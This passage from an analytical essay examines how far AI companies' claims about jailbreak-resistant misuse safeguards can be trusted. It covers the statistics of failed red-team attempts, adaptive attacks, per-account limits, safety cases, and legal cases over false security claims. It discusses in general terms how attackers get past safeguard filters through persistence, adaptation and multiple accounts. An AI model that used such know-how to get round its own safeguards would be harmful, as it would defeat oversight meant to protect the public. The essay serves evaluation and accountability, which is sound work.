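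Versions with the full safeguards had refused those requests all along. A tester who could use only the finished product would have found nothing wrong, although one of its two layers was barely working. The perfect score after the repair is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI knew by then which kind of request had exposed the fault.

Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that its leading models "undergo rigorous evaluations" and that it involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". These statements describe procedure, so a jailbreak of Gemini 4 or any other model would not disprove them. The page refers readers to safety reports and model cards for results.

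The table sets out how much a reader can learn from each of the main passages on its own.

| Passage | Attacker and test | Testers and effort | What counts as a failure | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2: "strong" safeguards | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology; no test named | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Fable 5.1: no critical jailbreak | Misuse in cybersecurity; type of test not given | Not given | A jailbreak at the top of a five-level scale | Fewer than Fable 5 at launch, more than Opus 5 |
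| GPT-6 Astra: 91.5% refused | Jailbreaks seeking forbidden help with hacking | OpenAI; effort not given | An answer instead of a refusal | Not given |
| GPT-6.2: adjusted after regressions | High-risk requests; no test named | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra | A fixed set of requests about evading screening | SecureBio; under three weeks | An answer instead of a refusal | Not given |

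### What a run of failed attacks proves

"Nobody has broken it" sounds like a statement about the safeguard, but how much it proves depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that each try succeeds with the same probability, p, whatever happened on earlier tries. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

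(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%. FAR.AI's minimum price for breaking the two strongest models is based on the same calculation.

If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Testers who fail 1,000 times therefore can't rule out that an equally persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed.

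The 0.3% is the top of the plausible range, not the best guess. If the true rate were 0.03%, the same attacker would have a 26% chance. A cruder method gives a single estimate by first assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in m further tries is then m/(n + m + 1), or about one half when n and m are both 1,000. Most people would expect a low rate before testing began, so one half is probably too high.

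By the same calculation, testers would have to fail about 58,000 times in a row to be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 tries had less than a 5% chance of success.

A filter that blocks a high percentage of attacks can still fail against someone who keeps trying. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the company's figure of "over 99%" for the filter Anthropic added after the June dispute. If a filter has exactly a 99% chance of blocking each independent attempt, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

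| Share of tries blocked | Chance of a success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.7% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

### Why real tries are not independent

These figures assume that each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed. But attackers learn from their failures, so later attempts are often more likely to work. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies, and static attacks almost never worked. Adaptive attacks also caused the gap between claimed and measured rates for the published jailbreak defences.

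Testers' attempts can also be too similar. If 1,000 submissions are variations on 50 ideas, and a filter that stops one variation on an idea tends to stop the others, the evidence is closer to 50 independent attempts than to 1,000. The upper limit is then 3/50, or 6%, rather than 0.3%.

Other facts favour the defender. A filter may give the same result every time it sees the same request, so repeating a blocked request gains nothing. Companies also watch for repeated attempts. OpenAI is stricter with accounts it judges to be higher risk, so an attacker's odds can get worse with each suspicious request. If a company closed each account after five blocked requests, an attacker with a 1% success rate per request would have about a 5% chance of getting through on each account and would need about 20 accounts on average. How serious an obstacle that is depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

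Neither correction has a standard size, so a reader can use 3/n to check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but not to predict what will happen to the product. To predict that, a reader would need the company to report how many distinct approaches its testers tried and how many blocked requests an account can make before somebody stops it.

### A thousand hours of what?

Companies often report hours instead of attempts, which makes the arithmetic harder. A thousand hours could mean six specialists working full-time for a month or 1,000 people trying for an hour each. The four winners of Anthropic's 2025 challenge needed about 50 hours each on average. If 1,000 people of the same skill had each stopped after an hour, they would probably have found nothing, and the company could still have reported 1,000 hours of testing.

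How much an hour of testing can reveal depends on the testers' access. Testers who can switch off one layer at a time, as SecureBio did, can find faults that the other layers hide. An attacker who can automate attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation is stronger than testers who can't.

Pay also affects how much effort testers make, as Schneier argued about cipher contests. A specialist who expects 50 hours of work and a 2% chance of winning $25,000 can expect to earn $10 an hour. An hourly fee pays for testers' effort even when they find nothing, so a report should include which kind of payment its testers received.

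### Principles for evaluating safeguards

Britain's AI Security Institute set out a fuller procedure in *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). It asks developers to work through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers and which kinds of misuse they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards that are meant to achieve it.
3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient, and record the limits of each piece of evidence.
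4. Plan how to reassess them after release, and what new findings would trigger a response.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan together are good enough.

The order matters because a developer who sets the requirement first can't choose it to fit the results. System cards often contain plenty of evidence but leave the pass mark unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made this complaint about a related part of Anthropic's November card. He agreed with Anthropic that the new model had not reached the next danger level for biology, but wanted to know what score would have meant that it had.

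The fourth step deals with safeguards changing after release, as Fable 5's biology filter did. No launch document can solve this problem, but a reassessment plan should specify which changes invalidate the old results.

The fifth step leads to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Nuclear power stations, railways and oil platforms have used safety cases for decades. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer and colleagues, some of them from the institute, worked through one for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer has testers estimate the effort needed to get past the safeguards, uses that estimate to model how many would-be attackers will give up, and keeps updating the result after release.

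An invented example shows what this adds to the number of hours needed to break a safeguard. Suppose that 200 people a year would try to use an unguarded model for a deadly attack, each with a 1% chance of success. The expected number of attacks is two a year. If a safeguard takes 50 hours to break and 95% of those people give up first, ten remain, and the expected number falls to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If someone then posts a working jailbreak online, breaking the safeguard takes almost no time, and each week until the repair adds about 0.04 expected attacks. Four such weeks a year would add more expected attacks than the ten people who break the safeguard themselves.

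The main objection to such models is that nobody knows the true values of the 200, the 1% or the 95%. But a company that justifies a release by saying "our testers spent 1,000 hours" also relies on guesses of this kind, and the safety case states them so that critics can challenge them. A critic of this safety case would probably start with the 95%, because the people most determined to kill are the least likely to give up.

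A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger partly because they assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. AI developers who write their own safety cases are also tempted to assume their system is safe, and they are under pressure to release it on time, so someone outside the company needs to be able to challenge the argument before release.

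### What companies can reasonably leave out

Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details. Attackers can reuse a list of successful prompts until somebody fixes the weakness, and if they know a filter's exact threshold, they can work out how much they need to change to get past it. Even Kerckhoffs's principle does not require a company to publish everything.

But most of the missing information would be of little help to an attacker. A company can publish how many attempts were made, how experienced the testers were, what counted as success and what share of harmless requests was blocked, all without revealing how any attack worked. In a few sentences, SecureBio described a serious weakness and how it was found and fixed, without including anything a reader could use to build a weapon.

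Careful wording also deserves credit. OpenAI volunteered that jailbreak resistance had got worse, and Anthropic volunteered that Fable 5.1 would go on blocking benign work. In September OpenAI wrote in a system card's change log that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable, and the same is true of jailbreak tests. Companies will admit less if readers treat every admission as a scandal and every vague assurance as good news.

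### When a false claim has a price

Oracle paid no obvious penalty for "Unbreakable". Since then, US regulators have acted against companies whose security claims were specific enough to be false.

In November 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, announced a settlement with the video-calling company Zoom. Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption, which means that only the people in a call can decrypt it. The FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have let it read its customers' meetings. It also alleged that Zoom had promised to encrypt recordings as soon as a meeting ended, but left some unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. Zoom had to set up a security programme and submit to outside assessments, but paid no fine. Two of the five commissioners dissented. In 2021 Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to settle a private lawsuit that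 also covered other privacy complaints.

Evolv sold schools and other customers AI-based scanners that were supposed to detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In November 2024 the FTC accused it of making false claims about both abilities. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another. The school made the scanners more sensitive, and half of all alarms were then false. A safeguard classifier faces the same trade-off, so its detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its scanners' accuracy and let some schools cancel their contracts.

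In both cases the regulator could check a specific claim against the facts. "End-to-end" has an accepted meaning, and a scanner either detects a seven-inch knife or misses it. A claim of "strong safeguards" would be much harder to challenge, because a court might treat it as ordinary sales talk.

A California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), is aimed more directly at AI companies. It took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic names it in its system card as one of the regimes it must comply with. The law forbids developers of the most advanced models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to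 $1 million per violation from these larger companies.

The ban is narrower than it sounds. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, so the ban would not cover a false claim about blocking ordinary scams. The law also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If Anthropic had looked properly and found no critical jailbreak, a later discovery would not make its September statement unlawful. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company of this size.

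A ban on false statements could encourage companies to stick to vague ones, which Herley showed are impossible to refute. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new leading model and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.
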